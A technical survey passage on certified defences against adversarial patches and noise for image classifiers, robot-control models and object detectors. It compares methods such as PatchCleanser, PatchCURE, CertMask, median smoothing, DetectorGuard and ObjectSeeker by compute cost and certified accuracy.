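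House numbers and traffic signs are both difficult because one mask can hide the digit that determines the label. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, measured this on 43 kinds of German traffic sign. With one mask on each picture, a small network with ordinary training misclassified about 3 percent of the pictures when the mask was at the border, but 50 to 59 percent when it was in one of the four central positions. A speed limit of 30 looks the same as a limit of 80 when the digits are hidden, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs had a certificate.

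The remedy is to train with the same masks that the defence uses. Each training picture gets two masks from the covering set, and half the time the first comes from the central 16 of the 36 positions. For a ResNet-50, this raised certified accuracy against a 2.4 percent patch from 4.8 to 60.0 percent, while clean accuracy under the defence fell from 96.1 to 93.7 percent. That certified accuracy is about twice what voting reached on traffic signs.

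The 55-point gain overstates the improvement over PatchCleanser as Xiang and colleagues designed it, because the baseline classifier was not trained on masked pictures and the original method included such training. The gain on house numbers suggests that ordinary Cutout would have closed much of the gap. The study also used 2,000 test pictures and trained each network once.

PatchCleanser can reduce accuracy if the classifier hasn't had mask-aware training. When Saxena and colleagues attacked each picture with a patch, the defence lowered the accuracy of a ResNet with ordinary training from 76.6 to 74.6 percent. After mask-aware training, it raised accuracy from 80.7 to 85.7 percent. The attacks targeted the undefended network, so an attack designed for the defence might do more damage.

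On ImageNet, better training has brought smaller gains. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists 64.9 percent certified and 82.4 percent clean accuracy for a transformer trained with a version of Greedy Cutout, another method that hides parts of the training pictures. This is 2.8 points more certified accuracy and 1.5 points less clean accuracy than Xiang and colleagues reported. Lyu and colleagues claim 75.5 percent certified accuracy for their own single-round method, but their theorems cover only how many masks hide the patch, not whether an attacker can forge the predictions made with the other masks.

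### Several labels and continuous actions

The double-masking argument works for any prediction that can be compared between masked copies of an image, so researchers have extended it to other tasks. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) applies it to multi-label classifiers, which can give one image several labels. The proof still holds if each label is treated as a separate yes-or-no prediction. A street scene could then have a certificate for "bus" but not for "bicycle" if a pair of masks can hide the bicycle.

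Robot control is harder because the output is a set of continuous numbers, which change slightly with every mask. In *CertVLA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) replace exact agreement with a tolerance for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They set the tolerance by measuring how much each pair of masks normally changes the action on clean runs. In use, the system looks for a first mask whose action stays within the tolerance when any second mask is added. If it finds one, it carries out that action and marks it as certified. Otherwise it uses the most consistent action it found, without a certificate.

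One of the second masks must hide the patch, so a certified action is always within the tolerance of an action the model would output with the patch hidden. A robot takes many actions in a row, and each one affects what its cameras record next, so Lu and colleagues certify a whole run only if every action in it passes. Even then, the certificate establishes only that the actions are close to those the model would output from clean, doubly masked images. It guarantees that the robot completes its task only if we also assume that actions this close are good enough to succeed.

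## What do patch certificates cost at inference?

A patch defence runs its network at least once to label an image, and it may need many more runs to certify one. The defender certifies a labelled test set once, before deployment. After that, the system only has to predict, so the compute needed for prediction matters most in practice.

### Predicting and certifying

With 36 masks, PatchCleanser labels a clean picture in 36 forward passes if all the one-mask predictions agree. Each disagreeing prediction can add 36 more passes. If a patch makes the classifier return a different label under every mask, the procedure may have to check 35 disagreeing predictions, for a total of 36 + 35 × 36 = 1,296 passes. An attacker who can't change the final label may therefore still slow the system down by a factor of up to 36. About half of the 1,296 passes are repeats, because the order of two masks makes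 no difference, so storing the results reduces the maximum to 666.

Certification runs the same 666 combinations on the clean picture and stops at the first wrong label. For the 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set, this takes at most 33 million passes. That many passes would take about two days at the 192 pictures per second that *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured for an undefended ViT-B.

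Certification adds almost no computation in the voting defences, because the vote counts that determine the label also give its lead over the other classes. PatchGuard and BagCert likewise need only some arithmetic on features the network has already computed.

### Times on a single graphics card

Xiang and colleagues timed PatchCleanser and earlier defences on ImageNet, processing one image at a time on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. The accuracies in the table are percentages, and the certified accuracies are for a patch covering 2 percent of the image.

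| Defence | Time per picture (ms) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, ViT-B, 36 masks | 672 | 83.8 | 62.2 |
| PatchCleanser, ViT-B, 4 masks | 79 | 82.7 | 44.3 |
| Derandomized smoothing, ResNet-50 | 4,740 | 44.4 | 14.0 |
| PatchGuard | 44 | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| BagCert | 14 | 45.3 | 22.7 |

Derandomized smoothing is the slowest method because it runs the network once for each image column, while PatchGuard and BagCert run it only once per image. PatchCleanser's running time is roughly proportional to the number of masks. With four masks, it takes less than twice as long as PatchGuard and certifies 18 percentage points more images.

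The masked copies don't depend on one another, so several graphics cards can process them at the same time. Xiang and colleagues also suggest defending only some of the frames in a video. At 672 milliseconds per frame, one card could defend about one frame in 20 of a 30-frame-per-second video.

### Making column voting faster

Salman and colleagues greatly sped up column voting. They timed 1,024 ImageNet images on an A100, a faster data-centre card, and excluded data loading.

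| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time for 1,024 pictures (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no defence | 76.1 | – | 0.67 |
| ViT-B, no defence | 81.8 | – | 0.95 |
| Column voting, ResNet-50 | 51.5 | 18.3 | 149.5 |
| Column voting, ViT-B | 69.3 | 38.3 | 31.5 |
| Column voting, ViT-B, every tenth column | 68.3 | 36.9 | 3.2 |

The smoothed ResNet-50 takes about 223 times as long as the undefended one, nearly as long as 224 separate runs. A convolutional network processes the blank parts of an ablation like any other pixels, so hiding most of the image saves no time.

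A vision transformer can skip the blank parts by leaving out their tokens. ViT-B uses a 14-by-14 grid of 196 tokens for a whole 224-by-224 picture. A 19-pixel column usually overlaps two columns of this grid and sometimes three, so the transformer needs only 28 or 42 tokens. Each token includes its position in the picture, so the remaining tokens keep their positions when the blank ones are dropped. Leaving out the blank tokens hardly changes accuracy on the ablations.

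The transformer's attention step compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. The other steps process each token separately and account for most of the computation when there are few tokens. An ablation with 28 tokens should therefore take about a seventh as long as a whole picture. At that rate, 224 ablations would take about 32 times as long as one undefended pass, and the measured figure was 33. This saving made the smoothed ViT-B faster than a smoothed ResNet-18, which took 39.8 seconds, even though the ViT-B has about seven times as many weights.

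Striding reduces the number of ablations by using only every sth column. A patch of width m can then touch at most

⌈(m + b − 1)/s⌉

columns of width b. For a 32-pixel patch, 19-pixel columns and a stride of 10, this is 5 of 23 columns, compared with 50 of 224 without striding. The patch controls about the same share of the votes, so the certificate loses little. With both savings, column voting on ViT-B takes about five times as long as an undefended ResNet-50.

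Salman and colleagues print this formula with s in place of b in the numerator, but their results fit the version above. At a stride of 10, patches 23 and 32 pixels wide can each touch five columns, and the certified accuracy is 36.9 percent for both.

The formula also assumes evenly spaced columns, but a stride of 10 does not divide 224. If the columns start at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 220, the last starts only 4 pixels before the first, counting around the edge of the image. A 32-pixel patch at the left edge then touches six columns, those starting at 210, 220, 0, 10, 20 and 30. The lead would have to exceed 12 votes instead of 10, so 36.9 percent would be slightly too high for this layout. A stride of 8 divides 224 and avoids the problem.

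### Repeating only part of the network

PatchCleanser runs the whole network for every mask, while PatchGuard runs a network with small receptive fields only once. PatchCURE combines the two approaches by splitting a network into a front part with small receptive fields and a back part with large ones. The front part runs once per image to produce features. The defender then applies PatchCleanser's two rounds of masks to those features and runs only the back part for each mask.

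In the main version, the front part of a ViT-B divides the image into seven vertical strips, each 32 pixels wide, and tokens attend only to tokens in their own strip. A 32-pixel patch can overlap at most two neighbouring strips, so it can't affect the features of the other five. There are six masks, one for each pair of neighbouring strips, so at least one mask hides every feature the patch could have changed. The double-masking proof then applies to features as it does to pixels.

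The defender chooses where to split the network's 12 attention layers. If the split comes after layer 12, the back part only averages the features and applies one linear layer, so running it dozens of times takes almost no time. An earlier split lets more layers combine information from the whole image, but those layers must run again for every mask.

Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCURE and other defences for a patch covering 2 percent of the image. They used an RTX A4000 workstation GPU and batches of four images, and the times include loading the data.

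| System | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, no defence | 83.7 | – | 191.7 |
| PatchCURE, split after layer 12 | 78.3 | 44.2 | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, split after layer 11 | 79.1 | 45.9 | 109.0 |
| PatchCURE, split after layer 6 | 81.8 | 47.5 | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE, split before layer 1 | 82.2 | 47.8 | 19.7 |
| PatchCleanser, faster setting | 82.0 | 55.1 | 12.5 |
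| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | 82.5 | 61.1 | 2.1 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6 | 26.0 | 177.4 |
| BagCert | 45.3 | 22.7 | 181.4 |

The fastest version of PatchCURE is almost as fast as the undefended network. PatchGuard runs at a similar speed, but PatchCURE's clean accuracy is 24 points higher and its certified accuracy is 18 points higher. Some of this gain comes from using a transformer. With BagNet-17, the kind of network PatchGuard uses, PatchCURE had 65.4 percent clean accuracy and 44.1 percent certified accuracy at 115 images per second. So the certified gain comes mostly from better training and double masking, while the transformer mainly improves clean accuracy and speed.

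Moving the split from layer 12 to the start of the network raises certified accuracy by only 3.6 points and cuts the speed by a factor of almost ten. Even with the earliest split, certified accuracy is 13 points below PatchCleanser's best. The shape of the masks probably explains most of this gap, because two strip masks can hide four of the seven strips, or 57 percent of the picture, while two masks from a PatchCleanser set of 36 hide at most 16 percent.

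Smaller regions allow smaller masks, but more of them are needed. With regions of 32 by 32 pixels and the earliest split, PatchCURE certified 61.6 percent of pictures at 2.0 pictures per second, about the same as PatchCleanser. Strips 16 pixels wide gave 53.8 percent at 8.3 pictures per second, both slower and less robust than PatchCleanser's faster setting. PatchCURE is therefore most useful to a defender who needs more than about 20 pictures per second on this hardware.

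Using a larger network also trades speed for accuracy. A ViT-Large split after its last layer labelled 58 images per second, with 80.3 percent clean and 47.7 percent certified accuracy. A ViT-B split after layer 9 had almost the same speed and accuracy but used less than half the memory, 516 megabytes instead of 1,203.

A defender who needs only an alarm can use just the first round of masks and raise the alarm whenever the predictions disagree. The fastest PatchCURE model then guarantees either the right label or an alarm on 64.7 percent of pictures, at 197 pictures per second. Minority Reports reaches 74.3 percent with a full ViT, but at only 2.5 pictures per second. Clean accuracy falls to the same percentages because false alarms count as errors.

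Speeds from different studies are hard to compare. In the PatchCURE experiments, column voting with ViT-B and 37-pixel columns processed 0.8 images per second. Salman and colleagues reported a time equivalent to 17 images per second for a model with the same clean and certified accuracy. The two studies used different GPUs and batch sizes and treated data loading differently. PatchGuard took three times as long as BagCert on the RTX 2080 Ti, but the two ran at nearly the same speed on the A4000.

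### Does one round of masks suffice?

CertMask, by Lyu and colleagues, does away with the second round. They claim that its cost grows only linearly with the number of masks, and that it certifies up to 13.4 points more pictures than PatchCleanser. Its masks overlap so that k of them hide the patch wherever it lies, with k = 6 in the main experiments. The label then follows from a simple rule:

1. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
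2. If they disagree and one label appears exactly k times, return that label as the certified prediction.
3. Otherwise, return the majority label.

Step 2 assumes that the k masks that hide the patch all give the right label. But an attacker may control every other prediction, so a wrong label could also appear k times.

In the ImageNet setting with a 32-pixel patch and 48-pixel masks, the formula of Lyu and colleagues gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. Suppose six of them hide the patch on a picture of a dog and give "dog", while the attacker makes another six give "fox" and the remaining 1,164 give "cat". Two labels appear exactly six times, and the rule doesn't determine which to return. A tie-breaking rule can't solve this, because a picture of a fox with a patch under the other six masks could produce the same labels.

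The attacker doesn't need a tie. If one extra mask gives "dog" and all the others give "cat", "dog" appears seven times. No label then appears exactly six times, so step 3 returns "cat". This could easily happen by accident. Neighbouring masks are only about 5 pixels apart in one direction and 8 in the other, so some masks leave only a thin strip of the patch visible, and the classifier may well still return "dog" for those copies.

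The number of masks that hide the patch isn't always six either. Along one axis, a 48-pixel mask can start at any of 17 positions and still hide a 32-pixel patch. With masks 8 pixels apart, one patch position in eight along that axis lies under three masks instead of two. At least nine masks then hide the patch, so the right label appears too often for step 2 to select it.

None of the paper's four theorems shows that the rule returns the right label, and Lyu and colleagues don't define the test they use to count a picture as certified. Their results suggest that it checks only whether the classifier is right under each mask applied alone. For patches covering 3 percent of the picture, certified accuracy was highest at k = 1, at 78.6 percent, and fell to 74.0 percent at k = 6. At k = 1, only one prediction is sure to be right, and the attacker may control the others. A real guarantee should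 therefore be hardest to obtain at k = 1, whereas a test of one mask at a time gets easier with fewer masks.

Such a test would support raising an alarm but not recovering the right label. CertMask's 75.5 percent for 2 percent patches is close to the 74.3 percent of Minority Reports, which guarantees only an alarm. The 13.4-point gain over PatchCleanser's 62.1 percent therefore seems to come from a weaker condition and isn't evidence of a better certificate.

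The claim about cost is also misleading. One round does take a number of passes proportional to the number of masks, but CertMask uses 1,176 masks in this setting, while PatchCleanser uses 36. CertMask therefore needs about 33 times as many passes on an image where the masked predictions all agree. It also needs more passes than PatchCleanser's worst case, which is 666 if PatchCleanser stores its results. Lyu and colleagues report no running times.

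### A second round with linear cost

PatchCleanser has a variant, called challenger masking, that needs only linear compute in the worst case and has a proven guarantee. It begins with the usual round of single masks. If the predictions disagree, it picks two masks that gave different labels, applies both to the image and runs the classifier again. It keeps the mask whose label matches the new prediction and discards the other. It repeats this until all the remaining masks have the same label.

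Suppose a picture meets PatchCleanser's two-mask condition. Any pair of masks that includes the one hiding the patch then produces a clean picture with two masks, which the classifier labels correctly. The mask that hides the patch is therefore never eliminated, and the last remaining label is correct. If the prediction for a pair matches neither mask's label, the defender can safely discard both masks, because neither can be the one that hides the patch.

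Every comparison removes at least one mask, so 36 masks allow at most 35 comparisons. The total is at most 71 passes, compared with 666 or 1,296 for double masking. This also limits how much an attacker can slow the system down. Certified accuracy stays the same because the condition on the clean image is the same.

Challenger masking has slightly lower clean accuracy than double masking, according to Xiang and colleagues. If a mask over a dog's head changes the prediction to "sheep", adding one other mask may well give "sheep" again, and the mask that gave "dog" then loses. Double masking makes this error less often because all 36 second masks have to agree. Both procedures take 36 passes on clean pictures with unanimous predictions, so challenger masking saves time only when the predictions disagree.

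### Fast defences for small devices

Even 36 passes may be too many for a camera or robot with a small processor. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for such devices that runs on the CPU while the GPU runs the classifier. It divides the picture into small windows and measures how strongly the pixel values in each window depend on those in neighbouring windows. It then simplifies the contents of the most unusual windows to weaken any patch.

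The defence works with existing classifiers without retraining. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested it on two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Orin and the Orin Nano. They report that it restored up to 77 percent of a model's accuracy under attack and used less time and energy per image than the defences they compared it with.

But PatchBlock has no certificate, and its developers acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to it may reduce its robustness. The attacker could try to design a patch whose statistics resemble those of the surrounding image.

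## Why do the certificates cover classifiers, and how far do they reach object detectors?

Every proof described so far depends on the classifier returning one label from a fixed list. Gaussian smoothing and column voting compare the winning label's lead with how much an attacker can change the vote. The semidefinite bounds compare the scores of two labels, and PatchCleanser checks whether masked predictions agree. An attack succeeds only if it changes the label, so a proof only has to show that the label can't change.

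Many practical systems, such as self-driving cars, need an object detector rather than a classifier. A detector returns a list of boxes, each with four coordinates, a label and a confidence score.

### What a detector returns

The length of a detector's output list varies from picture to picture. A typical detector first proposes far more boxes than there are objects. A filter called non-maximum suppression then discards the boxes with low scores. It keeps the highest-scoring box remaining, removes the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats these two steps until it has kept or removed every box.

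A detector's box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box closely enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common threshold is 0.5. For example, if the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right and 20 too low, the IoU is 0.47, so the box counts as incorrect.

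Recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. Average precision (AP) is the precision averaged over different levels of recall.

Attackers also have more options against a detector than against a classifier. They can make it miss an object, report one that isn't there or mislabel one. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) mentions attacks that only slow the detector down.

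### Where the classifier proofs stop working

We can count votes across noisy copies of a picture only if the model answers the same question about each copy. Suppose a detector lists three dogs from left to right but misses the first dog on one copy. The second dog is now first on that copy's list, so a vote on "box 1" would combine boxes around two different dogs.

Averaging the coordinates doesn't solve this. If the detector puts the left edge of a box at pixel 100 in half the copies and at pixel 300 in the other half, because it found different dogs, the average is 200, where there may be only grass.

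Certifying a detector's whole list of objects as a single label is too strict, because a one-pixel shift in one box would count as a successful attack, and one fragile object would leave the entire image without a certificate. PatchCleanser's agreement test has the same problem. A mask over the back half of a bus makes the detector draw a shorter box, so the predictions on the masked copies differ even when there is no attack.

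The filter also causes sudden changes. Suppose two proposed boxes overlap on the same dog, one around the whole animal with a score of 0.80 and one around its head and chest with a score of 0.79. A tiny change in the scores can reverse their order, and the filter then keeps the smaller box and removes the larger one. A limit on how far the scores can move is therefore not enough to keep the output the same.

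In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) add that detectors take far more computation to train than classifiers, so defences that require special training are less attractive. They treated the whole detector, including its filter, as a black box that turns a picture into numbers.

### Why a median can be certified

One of these numbers is, for example, the left edge of a particular box, and we assume for now that we can identify the same box in every noisy copy.

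Using the mean over the noisy copies as the smoothed coordinate gives a very loose bound. The smoothing theorem as Salman and colleagues stated it applies to the average of any function with values between 0 and 1, and we can rescale a coordinate to that range. Chiang and colleagues used noise with σ = 0.25 and allowed changes of l2 norm up to 0.36, which is 1.44 standard deviations of the noise. Suppose a picture is 640 pixels wide and every noisy copy puts the edge of a box at exactly pixel 320. The mean is halfway along the range, and since Φ(−1.44) is 0.075 and Φ(1.44) is 0.925, the theorem guarantees only that the mean stays between pixels 48 and 592.

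The bound is loose because it uses only the mean. The mean would also be 320 if half the copies gave 0 and half gave 640, and an attacker could then move the mean a long way.

The median avoids this problem because it depends on how many copies fall on each side of a value, not on how far away they are. For any pixel position t, we can ask whether the edge in each noisy copy is at t or further left. This is a yes-or-no question, so the smoothing theorem limits how much the share of "yes" answers can change.

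Let t be the 92.5th percentile of the edge's position over the noisy copies of the clean picture. At least 92.5% of those copies then have the edge at t or further left, and Φ⁻¹(0.925) is 1.44. An attack of norm 0.36 can lower this value by at most 1.44, to 0, which is Φ⁻¹(0.5). At least half of the attacked picture's noisy copies therefore still have the edge at t or further left, so their median position cannot lie to the right of t. The same argument in the other direction gives a lower limit at the 7.5th percentile.

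For any l2 radius r, the median after an attack must lie between the percentiles

Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ)

of the values on noisy copies of the clean picture. If 90 percent of those copies put the edge between pixels 310 and 330, with 5 percent on either side, the median stays between 310 and 330 wherever the outliers are. This also works for outputs with no upper or lower limit, for which the bound on the mean gives no guarantee at all.

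### Matching the boxes across noisy copies

To apply this to a detector, Chiang and colleagues had to turn each variable-length list of boxes into a fixed set of numbered slots. They sorted the boxes by the position of their centres, so that the same object tends to land in the same slot on every copy. They also divided the boxes into bins, one for each combination of label and cell in a 3-by-3 grid over the picture, so that a dog the detector finds on only some of the copies can't shift the cars into different slots. If a copy has fewer boxes than slots, the empty slots are set to infinity.

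If a slot is empty on more than 7.5 percent of the noisy copies, the 92.5th percentile of its coordinates is infinite. The box then has no certificate, and an attacker might be able to make it vanish. In practice the requirement is stricter, because the defender estimates the percentiles from samples. With the 2,000 copies and 99.999 percent confidence level used in the experiments, the slot has to be filled on about 95 percent of the copies.

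When all four coordinates have finite limits, the defender finds the smallest IoU that any box within those limits can have with the true box. The worst box has each coordinate at its lower or upper limit, so checking 16 boxes is enough. If the limits lie evenly on both sides of the true edges, a certificate at an IoU of 0.5 allows each edge to move by at most 15 percent of the box's width or height. This is 15 pixels for an object 100 pixels across, but only 3 pixels for one 20 pixels across. The label counts as a fifth coordinate, and its two limits must be equal.

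### What median smoothing achieved

Chiang and colleagues tested the popular detector YOLOv3 on 5,000 pictures from COCO, a dataset with 80 kinds of everyday object. The detector had not been trained on noisy pictures, so they put a denoiser in front of it. The table gives AP in percent at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with boxes sorted by location. Certified AP is a lower bound on the AP under any change of l2 norm below 0.36.

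| Version | Clean AP | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 without smoothing | 48.7 | – |
| Smoothed, no bins | 21.5 | 1.2 |
| Smoothed, bins by label | 29.8 | 3.3 |
| Smoothed, bins by location and label | 32.0 | 4.2 |
| The same, without the denoiser | 9.5 | 0.4 |

The best smoothed version of YOLOv3 loses a third of the detector's clean AP, and its certified AP is only about 4 percent. The certified radius is also small. Changing one colour value of one pixel by 92 brightness steps uses up all of it. Without smoothing, Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN were slightly more accurate than YOLOv3, but their certified AP was only 1.7 and 1.5 percent.

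The figures are low partly because certified AP accounts for all three kinds of attack. A hidden or relabelled object lowers the certified recall. Certified precision accounts for invented objects by dividing the number of certified boxes by the largest number of boxes the detector could return after any permitted change.

The bound may also be loose. An actual attack within the same radius lowered recall by only 1.1 percent, and Chiang and colleagues concluded that the detector is probably much more robust than they could prove. But the attack took only 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies, so a stronger one might have lowered recall further.

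Smoothing each image took 2,000 runs of the detector and 2,000 of the denoiser. Lébé and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle where detection has to be fast.

### Patches that hide objects: DetectorGuard

Patch defences for detectors have concentrated on attacks that hide objects. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) describes experiments in which people evaded detection by wearing a T-shirt with a printed pattern, and others in which a printed patch hid objects some distance away. The patch doesn't have to touch its target because a detector also uses the object's surroundings.

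DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector alongside a patch-resistant classifier that, like PatchGuard, uses small receptive fields. The classifier labels each window of the image as containing an object or only background, and these labels are combined into a map of where objects seem to be. DetectorGuard then compares this map with the detector's boxes and raises an alert if no box covers a large cluster of evidence for an object. Otherwise, it returns the boxes unchanged.

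The patch-resistant classifier makes many mistakes, but most of them do no harm on clean pictures. If it misses an object that the detector has found, DetectorGuard keeps the detector's box. If it confuses a bicycle with a motorbike, the map doesn't change, because the map doesn't record labels. The classifier can cause a false alert only if it finds evidence of an object where there is none.

To hide an object without an alert, an attacker has to remove it from both the boxes and the map. The classifier sets negative evidence to zero, so a patch can at worst erase the evidence that the features it reaches add to the map. For each patch position, the defender leaves out those features and checks whether the rest still produce a large cluster inside the object's true box. If they do at every position, and the detector finds the object on the clean picture, the object has a certificate. This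 guarantees that, whatever the patch contains, either a box will cover part of the object or the defence will raise an alert.

The word "some" makes this guarantee considerably weaker. The attacker may be able to make the detector draw one large box around the whole picture, which doesn't show where anything is. That box covers all the evidence on the map, so there is no alert, and it covers part of every object, so the guarantee still holds.

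The box can also have any label. Xiang and Mittal argue that this matters less than it seems, because a car that mistakes another car for a pedestrian will still stop. Where the label does matter, as with traffic signs, they suggest passing the contents of the box to a patch-resistant classifier. That classifier's certificate would apply to only one crop of the picture, though, and the attacker may be able to change the crop by moving the edges of the box.

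### ObjectSeeker

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) drops the patch-resistant classifier and instead runs an ordinary detector on masked copies of the picture. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, evenly spaced. Each line divides the picture into two parts, and hiding one part at a time gives 120 masked copies. If a line doesn't cross the patch, one of its two masks hides the patch completely. Unlike PatchCleanser, *ObjectSeeker* uses the same masks for every patch, so the defender doesn't have to assume a patch size in advance.

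PatchCleanser needs a second round of masks because it must choose one label, and the masked copies of the image can produce different labels. A detector can return any number of boxes, so ObjectSeeker can keep the boxes it finds in each masked copy. The attacker can't remove the boxes found in a copy where the mask hides the patch.

The detector finds most objects under many different masks, so keeping every box would produce many duplicates. To reduce them, ObjectSeeker also runs the detector on the unmasked picture. It removes any box from a masked copy if a box with the same label from the unmasked picture covers more than 60 percent of it. It then groups the remaining boxes by overlap and replaces each group with one box that encloses it.

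An attacker can try to exploit this step by creating a box on the unmasked picture that removes the good one. Let o be the object's true box, m the box found with the patch hidden, and b a box that removes m. Writing |·| for area, b covers more than 0.6|m| of m. Some of that may lie outside the object, but no more than the part of m that is itself outside. The share of the object that b covers is therefore more than

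(0.6|m| − |m outside o|) / |o|.

For example, if the object has an area of 100, and m has an area of 60 with 6 of it outside the object, any box that removes m must cover more than 30 percent of the object. If no such box exists, m remains, and combining it with other boxes only makes it larger. An object is certified if, for every patch position, some mask hides the patch and gives a box for which this minimum share of the object exceeds a chosen threshold.

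In the main experiments the threshold is zero, so a box with the right label needs to cover only part of the object. This holds whenever more than 40 percent of m lies on the object.

### How many objects have a certificate?

Xiang and colleagues tested both defences on COCO and Pascal VOC, which has 20 kinds of object. They used the same detector, YOLOR, and a square patch covering 1 percent of the picture. A patch counts as far away if it is more than 10 percent of the picture's height and width from the object, and as over the object if any of it lies within the object's box. The last three columns show the percentage of all objects with a certificate. They set the score threshold so that, without an attack, the detector finds 80 percent of the objects in VOC and 60 percent of those in COCO.

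| Dataset and defence | Clean AP | Patch far away | Patch close | Patch over the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, DetectorGuard | 93.0 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| VOC, ObjectSeeker, any label | 93.2 | 61.9 | 49.8 | 21.5 |
| VOC, ObjectSeeker, right label | 92.9 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| COCO, DetectorGuard | 69.6 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| COCO, ObjectSeeker, any label | 69.8 | 44.6 | 31.8 | 18.1 |
| COCO, ObjectSeeker, right label | 69.3 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |

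Without a defence, clean AP is 94.3 percent on VOC and 70.3 percent on COCO, so both defences lower it only slightly. DetectorGuard also raised false alerts on 5.2 percent of clean VOC images and 2.4 percent of clean COCO images.

The last column matters most when the attacker can choose the patch's position, because Xiang and colleagues found that the objects certified against a patch over them are exactly those certified against a patch anywhere in the picture. With YOLOR, that is 18.0 percent of VOC objects. Replacing YOLOR with a transformer-based detector raised this share only to 22.5 percent, while the share for faraway patches rose from 58.9 to 68.0 percent. On COCO, the replacement lowered both shares.

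Some of these failures are unavoidable, because about 47 percent of COCO objects are smaller than the patch, which can often cover them completely. Only 10 percent of VOC objects are that small, so the shape of the masks is probably a larger problem there. A mask that covers everything on one side of a line must hide more than half of an object to hide a patch at its centre. If the object is 200 pixels wide and the patch is 50, at most a 75-pixel strip of the object stays visible.

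The large masks make the certificates less sensitive to the patch's size and shape. When the patch grew from 1 to 10 percent of the picture, the certified share hardly changed for patches far from the object or close to it, but it fell for patches over the object. Rectangular patches with the same area as the square patch and aspect ratios from 16:1 to 1:16 also gave similar results.

A test with two patches is less convincing because it checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions. On 200 VOC pictures, Xiang and colleagues report certificates for 51.7 percent of objects when both patches are far from the object and 5.1 percent when they can be over it. A certificate has to hold for every pair of positions, so checking them all could lower these figures but not raise them.

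ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times for each picture, while DetectorGuard takes about twice as much computation as the detector alone. When computation is limited to less than about 20 times the detector's normal amount, DetectorGuard certifies more objects than ObjectSeeker. Spreading the masked copies of each picture over eight graphics cards made ObjectSeeker 6.6 times as fast, and with further savings it could process 25 VOC pictures per second.

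### What the patch certificates leave open

ObjectSeeker returns boxes where DetectorGuard may only raise an alert, but this alone does not make the certificate stronger. Xiang and colleagues point out that a defence could replace every alert with a set of boxes around the whole picture, one for each label. Each object would then lie inside a box with the right label, which is all the certificate requires. In practice, ObjectSeeker's boxes are usually much more useful than these whole-picture boxes.

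ObjectSeeker also has a version that certifies an IoU of at least 0.5, the usual standard for a correct box. It works only for faraway patches, because a mask that stays clear of the object leaves its box almost unchanged, so the defence can identify duplicates by their IoU. With YOLOR, it certified 48.3 percent of VOC objects and 37.8 percent of COCO objects. For patches close to an object or on it, neither DetectorGuard nor ObjectSeeker guarantees that the box is in the right place.

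Neither defence rules out invented objects. The certificates only cover attacks that hide objects, so an attacker can make the detector report a pedestrian on an empty road without violating them. ObjectSeeker may make this easier, because it also keeps boxes from masked copies of the image in which the patch is still visible. An attacker can also add a box with the wrong label to an object that already has a correct one without violating the certificates.

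### Newer detectors and segmentation

Two papers from 2025 certified detectors by bounding what the network computes, as the methods for small classifiers do. According to Lébé and colleagues, Noémie Cohen and colleagues bounded the worst-case IoU for single-object detectors, which avoids having to match boxes. Nirala and Sarkar trained a modified YOLOv2 to find runways in crops of 128 by 128 pixels and used interval bounds to certify it against small changes to every pixel. Lébé and colleagues judge that neither approach can yet handle large detectors and datasets.

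Lébé and colleagues' own detector, LipSSD, is a version of an older design called SSD. They limited how much most of its layers can increase the distance between two inputs, so a small change to the picture can change the label scores only a limited amount. But they left the part that predicts box coordinates unconstrained and kept the usual filter. Limiting the scores alone cannot certify the boxes, and they state that LipSSD is not a certified detector.

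LipSSD's results come from attacks. On VOC, an attack of l2 norm 3 that tries to hide objects reduced the AP of an ordinary SSD from 78.7 to 2.2 percent. LipSSD kept 37.4 percent, but its clean AP was only 56.6 percent. LipSSD lost much less on KITTI, a dataset of street scenes with three kinds of object. Its clean AP was 76.8 percent, compared with 79.8 percent for the ordinary SSD, and under an attack of norm 1 its AP was 75.9 percent, compared with 32.7 percent. These attacks are several times larger than the radius that median smoothing certified, but a stronger attack could lower the figures. LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as an ordinary SSD, but no longer to run.

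Certificates extend more easily to semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel, than to object detection. The number of outputs is fixed and each label comes from a fixed list, so every pixel is a small classification problem and there are no boxes to match. In 2025, Massena and colleagues certified segmentation using networks that limit how much a change in the input can change the output.

A defender using randomized smoothing to certify each pixel would also have to account for the number of pixels. A 224 by 224 picture has 50,176 pixels, so a 0.001 chance of error at each could produce about 50 false certificates per picture. Keeping the chance of any false certificate per picture to 0.001 takes about 2.6 times as many noisy copies when the predictions on all the copies agree.

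### Do certified defences ignore detection?

Critics often say that certified defences ignore object detection, and this is true of the field's founding papers. Raghunathan and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues, and Levine and Feizi all wrote their proofs for classifiers and tested them only on classifiers. Research on defences in general has also favoured classifiers. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists ten earlier surveys, of which only one covers detection.

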